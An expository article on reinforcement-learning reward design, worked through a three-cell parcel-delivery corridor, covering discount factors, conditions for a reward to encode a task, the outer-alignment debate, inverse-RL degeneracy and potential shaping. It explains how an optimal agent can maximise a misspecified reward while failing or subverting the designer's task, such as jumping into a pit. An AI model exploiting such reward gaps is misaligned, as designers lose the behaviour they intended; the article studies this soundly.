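# Reward design and reward utilisation: why an optimal policy can fail the task its reward was meant to encode

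## Reward functions, policies and the two stages between a task and behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer who wants a task done, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game, writes a rule called the reward function that assigns these numbers, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward function stands in for the task, and the agent usually has no other information about what the designer wanted. An agent can therefore collect as much reward as its situation allows and still leave the task undone. This happens partly because of how people write reward functions and partly because of how those functions are then used.

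### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), introduces in a chapter titled *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a next state. Transition probabilities give the likelihood of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

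One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans and has two states, battery high and battery low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and runs flat with probability 1 − β. Each can gives a reward of 1, and each rescue after a flat battery gives a reward of −3. Whether the robot should search on a low battery depends on β, the number of cans a search turns up, and the weight given to later rewards.

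The reward function, R, assigns a number to each state, action or transition. Authors differ on whether it is part of the environment. Sutton and Barto include it because the agent cannot change it at will. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses "environment" to mean an MDP without its reward function, which leaves the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The second usage is better here because it separates the world from the designer's choice of numbers.

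A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run of behaviour, and that score is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step.

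The transitions are random, and sometimes the policy is too, so we judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all possible outcomes. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and it may have many. The textbook shows this on a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, where one special cell gives a reward of 10 and another gives 5. From the centre of the grid, going north and going west both lead to a cell with an optimal value of 19.8, so an optimal policy can go north, go west or toss a coin between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore refer to the *set* of optimal policies, although all of them share a single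 optimal value function.

A reward function determines a set of optimal policies, but not which of them the agent follows. If some of these policies do the task and others do not, knowing that the agent is optimal is not enough to tell whether it will do the task. In the extreme case, where the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot carrying a parcel starts in cell 1 of a row of three cells. In each cell it can go left, stay or go right. If it goes left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Every other move works, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Entering cell 3 delivers the parcel and ends the episode, meaning one complete run. The reward is 1 for entering cell 3 and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9.

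From cell 2, going right earns the reward at once, so the return is 1. From cell 1, going right twice earns 0 and then 1, and the 1 shrinks by one factor of γ:

0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Delay lowers the return. A robot that waits one step in cell 1 before setting off gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and one that never sets off gets 0.

Could some cleverer policy beat 0.9? Bellman's optimality equation answers that. It states that the optimal value of a state equals the best total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state:

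V*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V*(next state) ]

The value iteration algorithm starts with a guess of zero for every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. On the first pass, cell 2 gets the value 1, because going right from there earns 1, and cell 1 stays at 0. On the second pass, cell 1 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third pass changes nothing, so 0.9 and 1 are the optimal values. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains the history of rewards in the field more by this kind of convenience than by how much rewards can express.

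The only optimal policy is to go right in both cells. Of the nine deterministic policies (three actions in each of two cells), it is also the only one that brings the parcel from cell 1 to cell 3. So far, then, the reward function has worked as intended.

The next example changes only γ and keeps the reward function fixed. Murphy does this with a one-dimensional grid much like the corridor, and the results apply to the corridor too. The table gives the return from taking each action once and then acting optimally.

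| Discount factor | Cell 1: right | Cell 1: stay or left | Cell 2: right | Cell 2: stay | Cell 2: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. No action in cell 1 earns any immediate reward, so all three are equally good, and a robot that stays there for ever is following an optimal policy even though the parcel never arrives. This happens without any change to the reward or mistake in the optimisation.

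With γ = 1, delivering late is worth as much as delivering early. A robot that stays put 99% of the time and otherwise goes right needs 200 steps on average where two would do, yet its expected return is 1, which is optimal. In the table, every action ties for best at every moment, because the robot can always deliver later. But a robot that always breaks the tie by staying never delivers and gets a return of 0. So in this corridor with γ = 1, always taking an action with the highest optimal value does not guarantee an optimal policy, as it would if γ were below 1.

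Sutton and Barto give an exercise on nearly the same situation. A designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, and scores it by the undiscounted total. After a while the robot shows no improvement at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask whether the designer has effectively communicated what the robot should achieve. If the task was to escape quickly, the designer has not, because every escape earns the same total however long it takes. Elsewhere in the chapter they mention a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape. In the corridor, a penalty of 1 per step with γ = 1 makes the direct route worth −2 from cell 1, and every slower route is worse. A designer can therefore fix the fault through either the reward or the discount factor, which is one reason to look at them separately.

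### From a task to a reward, and from a reward to behaviour

Abel and colleagues use a story in which Alice is a designer with a task in mind and Bob is a learning agent who will pursue whatever reward she gives him. Alice has to turn her task into a signal that Bob can learn from. In a blog post on the same work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) say the task can be a phrase, such as "balance this pole", or an imagined state, such as any winning position on a chess board.

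The story separates the question of what a task is from the question of which learning signal can express it to Bob. Reinforcement learning often merges the two by treating the reward function as the definition of the task. Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as an answer to the second question only. On that view, Alice's task exists before any reward does, and her reward function is a good or bad translation of it. The translation can be difficult even if Alice is careful, because she may know every detail of the environment, while Bob has to learn about it through interaction and may be unable to represent the distinctions she cares about.

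The reward hypothesis says that a task can always be translated into a reward function. In Richard Sutton's version, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis outright in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for it to hold. Even where it does hold, it guarantees only that a suitable reward function exists, and Alice still has to find it.

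The reward function a designer writes down may well differ from what she wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two reward functions. One represents the designer's actual preferences, and the other is a proxy that the agent optimises. The proxy only approximates those preferences because they are complex and hard to specify exactly.

In reward design, a person starts with a task and produces a reward function, which is a rule for assigning numerical rewards. The next stage is reward utilisation, in which someone places the agent in an environment, sets a discount factor and runs an algorithm. These and the reward function together produce a policy. Alice may do both jobs herself, or another team may use her reward function years later with a different robot in a different building.

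Recent work on automated reward design has both stages in its formulas. *RDA* (2026), which presents a software agent that designs rewards, starts from an instruction I, which may be a text or a video. A learning algorithm L takes an environment E and a reward function R and returns a policy, L(E, R). A score S then measures how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The designer's problem is to find the R that makes

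S(L(E, R), I)

as large as possible. Design is the choice of R. Utilisation is the inner expression L(E, R), and R is only one of its ingredients. The instruction appears outside that expression: it enters the score, and the learning algorithm never receives it.

*MLREF* (2026), which uses language models to write reward functions, defines the problem in much the same way, but adds that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". That can be true only if everything else is held fixed. In the corridor, the same reward function gave prompt delivery at γ = 0.9 but at γ = 0 permitted no delivery at all.

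Researchers disagree about where the discount factor γ belongs. Abel and colleagues first say that Alice perhaps chooses γ along with the reward, but then treat it as part of the environment in their proofs. Murphy leaves it to the designer, who must choose both γ and the reward to reflect the desired behaviour. For Bowling and colleagues, the designer's preferences determine how to discount. Counting γ under utilisation is therefore a convention, but a sensible one, because a written reward function does not contain a discount factor and whoever uses it next can set a new one.

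Reward design is further complicated because rewards serve two purposes, a distinction that Abel and colleagues credit to Jonathan Sorg. Rewards define what the agent should achieve, and they can also act as a trail of "bread crumbs" that makes learning faster. Sutton and Barto warn against mixing the two. They advise rewarding a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. A designer who rewards captures usually understands chess well and adds the extra reward to help the program learn.

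In practice, an agent may also fail because it optimises badly. Real problems are large. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Learning algorithms therefore approximate, and some failures result from the approximation. But the robot that stayed in cell 1 with γ = 0 was following an optimal policy, so more computing power would not have changed its behaviour. To study failures like this one, it helps to assume that the agent always finds an optimal policy and ask what can still go wrong between the task and the policy.

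## What it means for a reward function to encode a task

Checking a reward function against a task requires a separate description of the task, and naming a goal may not be enough. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook four-by-three grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and standing at the start forever are both simply failures, although most designers would consider the fire worse. Abel and colleagues therefore describe tasks in three ways, and for each they give a condition under which a reward function "realises" the task.

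### Three kinds of task

The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. The corridor has nine deterministic policies, so it has 511 possible tasks of this kind. Each policy is named by its actions in cells 1 and 2, so right/stay goes right in cell 1 and stays in cell 2. The delivery task is the set containing only right/right.

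A reward function realises a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest possible value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, right/right has a value of 0.9 from cell 1 and the other eight policies have a value of 0, so the delivery reward realises the delivery task.

This condition compares policies only by their value from the start state, so it can't distinguish policies that differ only in states they never reach. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), Abel, Dabney and colleagues give a two-state example that carries over to the corridor. Suppose Alice wants the robot to wait in cell 1, and to go back there if it ever finds itself in cell 2. Her only acceptable policy is stay/left. But a robot that stays in cell 1 never reaches cell 2, so under any reward function stay/left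 has the same value from the start as stay/stay and stay/right, and it can't be the only policy with the highest value.

The textbook definition of an optimal policy compares values in every state, and Alice's task is easy to encode by that standard. A reward of 1 for each step the robot stays in cell 1 gives that cell a value of 10. From cell 2, going left at once is worth 9, waiting a step first is worth 8.1, and going right ends the episode with no reward. Stay/left is the only policy that is best in both cells. The choice of definition doesn't matter for a robot that always starts in cell 1, but it does for one that somebody moves to cell 2.

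Alice can also give a partial ordering of policies, in which she may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward function realises the ordering if, for every pair she does compare, the start-state values have the relation she specified (greater, smaller or equal). Suppose she prefers delivering to standing still in cell 1, and standing still to pacing between cells 1 and 2, which drains the battery. The delivery reward fails the second comparison because standing still (stay/stay) and pacing (right/left) both have value 0. Subtracting 0.1 for every move to the left lowers the value of pacing to about −0.47, which puts the three policies in the order Alice wanted.

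The remaining kind of task is an ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is a sequence of N states and actions beginning at the start state. A reward function realises the ordering if ranking trajectories by their discounted return over those N steps gives the same ordering. Trajectories can include behaviour that no deterministic policy produces. For example, a robot following a deterministic policy cannot wait one step in cell 1 and then set off, because if it stays there once it will stay there every time. With N = 3, γ = 0.9 and no reward after delivery, prompt delivery earns more than delivery one step late, which earns more than no delivery. If Alice ranks the outcomes that way, the reward realises her task. At γ = 1, prompt and late delivery earn the same return, so the reward does not realise it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task to reach the goal safely in under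 thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

### Equally good, or only better than the bad ones

Abel and colleagues use the name equal-SOAP, after "set of acceptable policies", for the demanding condition that all acceptable policies have exactly equal value. They also define a looser condition, range-SOAP, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. Formally, there is some ε ≥ 0 such that every acceptable policy comes within ε of the best possible value and all the others are worse.

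Suppose Alice would accept either delivery or the robot waiting in cell 2, where somebody can collect the parcel. The acceptable policies are then right/right and right/stay. She keeps the reward of 1 for delivery and adds a bonus b for each step the robot stays in cell 2. Starting from cell 1, moving to cell 2 and staying there forever is worth 0.9 × b/(1 − 0.9) = 9b, delivery is worth 0.9, and the other seven policies are worth 0.

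With b = 0.1, the two acceptable policies tie at 0.9, and the reward satisfies both conditions. With b = 0.05, waiting is worth 0.45, so the reward satisfies only the looser condition, with ε = 0.45. With b = 0.2, the reward again satisfies only the looser condition, but waiting is worth 1.8 and an optimal robot never delivers anything. This is not a fault if Alice finds either policy acceptable, as she said. If she actually preferred delivery, she needed to describe her task with an ordering of policies instead of a set of acceptable ones.

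Some tasks satisfy only the looser condition. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, in which the only unacceptable policy chooses action 2 in both states. The stricter condition requires all three acceptable policies to be optimal, so action 2 must be as good as action 1 in each state. But then choosing action 2 in both states is also optimal. Under the looser condition, the designer can reward action 2 less than action 1 in both states, which ranks the unacceptable policy last.

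### Some, every or exactly

Both conditions are about sets of policies, but an agent follows only one policy. If O is the set of optimal policies and G is the set of acceptable ones, the question is how O and G must overlap.

- *Some*: at least one policy in O is also in G.
- *Every*: all of O lies inside G.
- *Exactly*: O and G are the same set, which is the equal-SOAP condition.

The range condition is stronger than "every" and weaker than "exactly". It implies "every" because, if each acceptable policy has a higher value than each unacceptable one, any optimal policy must be acceptable. "Every" in turn implies "some", since a finite MDP always has an optimal policy. Four cases from the corridor show that none of these implications holds in reverse. Values are from cell 1.

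| Acceptable policies | Reward and discount factor | Some | Every | Range | Exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right/right | delivery, γ = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| right/right, right/stay | delivery plus bonus of 0.05, γ = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| right/right, right/stay | delivery, γ = 0.9 | yes | yes | no | no |
| right/right | delivery, γ = 0 | yes | no | no | no |

The "some" condition is very weak. It holds in the bottom row, where a robot that never moves is optimal. It also holds for the all-zero reward with any task that is possible in the environment. A reward that meets this condition allows an optimal agent to do the task but may give it no incentive to do so.

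If the agent is sure to be optimal, a designer needs the "every" condition, because it then doesn't matter which optimal policy the agent picks. The condition still allows rewards that rule out some acceptable behaviour. In the third row, the robot has to deliver, although Alice would have been just as happy for it to wait in cell 2. She loses nothing as long as delivery stays possible.

If someone locks the way into cell 3, no policy can earn the delivery reward, so all nine tie at 0. With the bonus of 0.05, waiting in cell 2 is still worth 0.45 and becomes the best policy. A change in the environment can therefore make the ranking below the top matter. The "every" condition ignores that ranking, and the range condition partly constrains it.

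### Policies that are almost optimal

Real agents seldom reach the exact optimum, so a designer might also want every policy whose value is within some tolerance of the best to do the task. The range condition does not guarantee this, because its ε only limits how far the acceptable policies may fall below the best. The designer wants to know how far below the best the highest-valued unacceptable policy is.

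Among the deterministic policies of the three-cell corridor, that gap is 0.9 when γ = 0.9. In a corridor of 21 cells with γ = 0.5, the delivery arrives as the twentieth reward and is worth 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.000002. Every optimal policy still delivers the parcel, but a robot that does nothing falls short of the optimal value by only about two millionths. Multiplying the reward by a million would widen the gap to about 2 without changing how the policies rank. A tolerance therefore means little without reference to the size of the rewards.

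Even in the short corridor, different kinds of failure can cause the same small loss of value. A robot that always delivers one step late has an expected return of 0.81. A robot that delivers promptly nine times in ten and otherwise never sets off has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.81. (Both robots need a little memory, which an optimal policy in an MDP does not.) If Alice can tolerate delay but not lost parcels, no threshold on expected return will admit the late robot and exclude the unreliable one.

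### Comparing scores on the task itself

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), start from a task metric, a number that measures how well a run went, rather than a list of acceptable policies. Their test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The metric counts the steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

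One can turn this metric directly into a reward: 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Learning from such a sparse reward can be slow, so designers usually write a denser one. Here a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues count it as encoding the task when its optimal policy matches the optimal policy for the sparse reward. By this test, 53% of the experts in their user study wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task. A reward function is sure to fail if it gives at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for either state without hunger, because the optimal policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking.

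In practice, a designer can apply the test by finding one policy that is optimal for the written reward and another that is optimal for the metric, then checking whether the first scores as well on the metric as the second. Food and water can occupy any two of the four corners, which makes twelve layouts. A reward that passes in one layout might fail in another, so a designer who wants to rely on it in all twelve has to run the comparison in each.

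A metric also measures how badly a reward fails, which a list of acceptable policies cannot do. But referring to "the" optimal policy obscures whether a claim holds for some optimal policies or for every one. Suppose that in the corridor at γ = 0, the metric is 1 if the parcel ever arrives and 0 otherwise. Every action in cell 1 ties, so a planning program that breaks ties by going right will return a policy that scores 1, and one that breaks ties by staying will return a policy that scores 0. Scoring the output of a single run can therefore show only that some optimal policy does the task. To show that they all do, one has to find the worst score among them.

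The metric is an undiscounted count, but the written reward has no optimal policy until a discount factor γ is chosen. Booth and colleagues had their experts choose both the reward and γ, so each reward passes or fails the test together with its γ.

### Outer alignment

AI safety researchers use the term outer alignment for a similar question, whether the objective used in training is the right one. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are "intent aligned". Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing that humans would judge bad or dangerous when perfectly pursuing the objective it acts on.

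This is the "every" version, with a different sort of task. Hubinger's definition is about avoiding bad actions, whereas our robot has to deliver parcels. A robot that stays in cell 1 forever fails the delivery task, yet it might well pass as intent aligned because it harms no one.

Hubinger wrote the post after a dispute over what "optimally" refers to. The dispute began with John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). Wentworth took outer alignment to mean that any system that performs well in the training environment also performs well in deployment, so a single counterexample is an outer alignment failure. One of his examples is a virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island and does poorly on the mainland. Evolution optimised the virus for success on the island, which was not a good proxy for success elsewhere.

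In the comments on Wentworth's post, Richard Ngo objected that this definition makes almost every problem an outer alignment problem. Training can never match deployment exactly or include every danger in advance, so the definition treats any failure in a situation the agent did not meet in training as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth replied that the training and deployment environments need not be identical, but that the training procedure has to cope with the kinds of change people care about. Ngo then suggested that Wentworth was using the term to judge an objective together with a training environment, while Ngo himself was using it to judge the objective alone.

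Ngo's objection in the thread was aimed at Wentworth, not Hubinger. Hubinger sided with Ngo, saying that his own definition depended only on the objective function and not on the training process. Wentworth pressed Hubinger on "infinite data", arguing that if a situation is rare in training but common in deployment, a policy can handle it badly with little effect on its training performance and then do badly in deployment, however much data there is. Hubinger answered that for reinforcement learning one can require optimality in the deployment MDP. Wentworth accepted that definition as valid but doubted that it was useful.

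Suppose the reward in the corridor example is 1 for reaching the delivery point, wherever that is. A robot trains in the usual corridor and learns to go right. Someone then moves it to a corridor with the delivery point at the left end, where it goes right and runs into the wall. For Wentworth this is an outer alignment failure, because a policy that was perfect in training failed in deployment. For Hubinger the reward is outer aligned, because an optimal policy in the new corridor would go left and deliver, and the fault lies in how the robot's learning carried over. If the reward had instead been 1 for reaching the right-hand end, the reward would be at fault under both definitions.

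Hubinger's version separates two faults with different remedies, which is a good reason to prefer it when discussing reward functions. *formal inner alignment prospectus* disagrees with treating errors from a change of environment as a separate problem, and counts some failures as outer ones because even a perfectly optimised system would have them. Another participant in the thread raised the opposite worry, that if we look at training alone, a reward of +100 for stepping into lava would count as outer aligned if there was no lava in training.

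One commenter in the thread defended "some", arguing that objectives whose optimal policies are *all* aligned are practically impossible to find, and that a realistic aim is an objective for which *some* aligned policy is optimal. The training data would then have to steer the system towards that policy. Designers often have to settle for this. But the reward alone then no longer encodes the task, and a change in the data can undo the result even if the reward stays the same.

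### A relation between four things

Hubinger described his definition as looking only at the objective function, but a reward function has optimal policies only within an MDP. If the definition refers to the deployment MDP, the same reward can be outer aligned in one deployment and not in another. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* openly accepts this dependence. Its test is whether outcomes would be good enough if the actual AI maximised the reward as well as it can, so it treats outer alignment as relative to a particular AI and its use.

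Abel and colleagues build the same dependence into their statement of the reward design problem. The input is a task and an environment, including its start state and γ, and the output is a reward function that realises the task in that environment. So "this reward encodes the task" is incomplete without the environment and discount factor. For an optimal agent, "reward function R encodes task T in environment E with discount factor γ" means that every policy that is optimal for R in E, at that γ, does T.

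A task defined as a set of acceptable policies is tied to its environment, because each policy gives actions for particular states. "Right/right" doesn't specify what to do in a building with forty rooms. Changing only the robot's starting position can also matter. If it starts in cell 2, right/right, stay/right and left/right all deliver in one step and tie at 1, so an optimal robot may follow any of them. The reward still encodes Alice's task if that task was delivery, though she now has three acceptable policies instead of one, but it no longer realises her task if that was literally the set containing only right/right. A designer therefore has to define what counts as doing a task in each of two environments before asking whether a reward encodes it in both.

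## The all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for every state, action and transition. Every run of behaviour then has the return

G = 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + … = 0

so every policy has an expected return of 0 from every state. No policy exceeds any other, which makes all of them optimal.

The proof holds for any environment and any discount factor, including γ = 1, and it covers randomised and history-dependent policies. In the corridor, all nine deterministic policies are optimal under the zero reward, but only right/right delivers the parcel. The policy the robot ends up following depends on its learning algorithm.

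The zero reward therefore passes the "some" test for every achievable task but fails the "every" test for any task that some policy fails. Of the corridor's 511 possible sets of acceptable policies, it passes the "every" test only for the set that contains all nine policies. If Alice orders policies instead, the zero reward realises her ordering only if she is indifferent between all the policies she compares. If she gives a metric, the worst score among the optimal policies is the worst score of any policy.

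The all-zero reward became a practical problem for researchers trying to infer a reward from behaviour, although nobody would write it to get a parcel delivered.

### From behaviour back to a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher watches an agent act and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. In the simplest version of the problem, the researcher knows the environment and the whole policy, and each state s has a reward R(s).

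We number the actions so that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state. P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, with one row per current state and one column per next state. The values of the observed policy satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

Lecture slides by Songhwai Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go from there to the result in a few lines. The policy is optimal if, in each state, the reward plus γ times the expected next value is at least as high for a₁ as for any other action. The reward R(s) is the same on both sides and cancels, and so does γ if it is above 0. This leaves P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

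(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every row and for every other action a

If R = 0, the left side is 0 whatever the matrices contain. The zero reward therefore explains every possible behaviour equally well.

In the corridor, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards for being in each cell, with the episode ending after cell 3. If the robot always goes right and γ is 0.9, the condition reduces to V(3) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(1), or

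r₂ ≤ 0.1r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.09r₃

The delivery reward (0, 0, 1) and the reward (−1, −1, −1) satisfy both inequalities, and the zero reward satisfies them with equality. Replacing ≥ with > would exclude the zero reward but would still allow (0, 0, 0.000001), which is hardly more informative.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that they maximised the gap between the observed action and the next best one, added up over the states. Doubling a reward function doubles the gap, so they also limited the size of the rewards. They then subtracted λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours simple functions that are zero in most states. A linear programme can solve this problem efficiently.

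In the corridor, the total gap is V(3) − V(1), which equals 0.19r₃ − 0.9r₂ − r₁. Suppose each reward has to lie between −1 and 1. With no penalty on size (λ = 0), the zero reward scores 0, the delivery reward scores 0.19, and the winner is (−1, −1, 1), with 2.09. Raising λ changes the winner:

| Penalty λ | Winning reward for cells 1, 2, 3 | Optimal behaviour from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, 1 | deliver promptly |
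| 0.5 | −1, −1, 0 | deliver promptly |
| 0.95 | −1, 0, 0 | go to cell 2, then anything that avoids cell 1 |
| above 1 | 0, 0, 0 | anything |

So a strong enough preference for simple rewards makes the method choose the zero reward again. Even when the method works, it chooses a reward that separates the observed policy well from other policies, which need not be the reward the robot was following and, in this example, is never the delivery reward.

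How to choose between candidate rewards is still a research question. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, start from all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour and propose a criterion for choosing a policy in a new setting.

### Zeros in disguise

A reward function can make every policy optimal even if none of its rewards is zero. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is 0 where an episode ends. Shaping gives a learner hints along the way without changing which policies are optimal. Every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, so every policy remains optimal when shaping is added to it.

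Let Φ be 1, 2 and 0 in the three cells of the corridor, with γ = 0.9. Shaping the zero reward produces these numbers:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| staying in cell 1, or hitting the wall | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| staying in cell 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| cell 2 to cell 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |

Prompt delivery has a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1, staying in cell 1 for ever has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and going to cell 2 and waiting there has a return of 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2/0.1) = −1. These returns are equal, although someone reading the table might conclude that the designer wanted the robot to reach cell 2 and, above all, not to deliver the parcel.

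The returns agree because the sum telescopes. The first step contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Cells 1 and 2 have potentials 1 and 2, so every policy is worth −1 from cell 1 and −2 from cell 2. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) includes a general proof that the return from such a reward depends only on where the agent starts.

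This also follows from the values of single actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) restates Ng and colleagues' result that shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in a state by Φ(state). Actions that tied at 0 before shaping therefore still tie, at −Φ(state).

If γ is below 1 and "optimal" means best from every state, every policy is optimal only when the expected reward is the zero reward with potential-based shaping. Suppose every policy is optimal. Then all actions in a state s have the same value, V(s), so the expected reward for each action equals V(s) − γ × expected V(next state). This is the zero reward shaped with the potential Φ = −V.

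A designer could produce a disguised zero by writing the shaping terms and forgetting to add the delivery reward. The function would still contain plausible hints, so inspecting its numbers one at a time would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the returns of a few very different policies would.

The disguise also depends on the discount factor. Here are the returns from cell 1 if somebody keeps the five rewards in the table above but changes γ:

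| Discount factor | Deliver promptly | Stay in cell 1 | Wait in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| γ = 0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| γ = 0.99 | −1.18 | −10 | −19 |

With the same five reward values, the optimal policy waits in cell 2 at γ = 0.5 and delivers the parcel at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9 the values encode no task.

Among all possible reward functions, those that make every action equally good in every state are rare. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, adding a random perturbation to the rewards almost surely leaves a single optimal action in each state. But a unique optimal policy is no better if it is unrelated to the task. If the robot in the corridor earns 0.001 instead of zero for staying in cell 1, its only optimal behaviour is never to set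 off.

### Why a constant reward is sometimes trivial and sometimes not

In a lecture on reward, David Abel and Michael Herrmann (2025) say that every policy is optimal for the zero reward and for constant rewards. This holds for constant rewards if runs never end, because a reward of c at every step then gives a return of c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise show that, if an agent's objective also favours randomness, one can recover its reward "up to a constant" from its behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

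In the corridor, delivery ends the episode, so the robot receives no further reward. With a constant reward of −0.1 per step, prompt delivery has a return of −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19, while never delivering has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Prompt delivery is therefore the only optimal behaviour, although the reward function contains no term for cell 3. With +0.1 per step, the returns are 0.19 and 1, so an optimal robot never delivers.

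Potential shaping explains the difference. If episodes never end, a constant reward c is the zero reward shaped with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If they do end, the potential must be 0 in terminal states, so this constant potential works only when c = 0.

The asymmetry comes from giving the end of an episode a value of zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes this as standard practice and a source of hidden bias. Any ending looks worse than continuing if all rewards are positive, and better if they are all negative. If the designer instead had the robot keep receiving −0.1 forever after delivery, every policy would be worth −1, so every policy would again be optimal.

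Some designers use the effect deliberately. Sutton and Barto give a constant reward of −1 for every step in a maze, which works because the agent can end the penalty only by escaping. Designers of walking robots usually want long episodes, because an episode tends to end early when the robot falls. The reward function in *HuMBLE* (2026), a system that trains robots on human motion, therefore includes a constant positive "survival" term at each step to discourage early termination.

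*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes two tasks built on this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes will do well on the negative task and badly on the positive one, whether or not it has learned anything from the expert.

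A constant penalty encodes "end the episode soon", which matches "deliver the parcel" only while delivery is the quickest way to end it. Suppose someone removes the wall to the left of cell 1, exposing a pit that also ends the episode. Going left now gives the robot a return of −0.1, whereas delivery gives −0.19, so the optimal policy is to jump into the pit.

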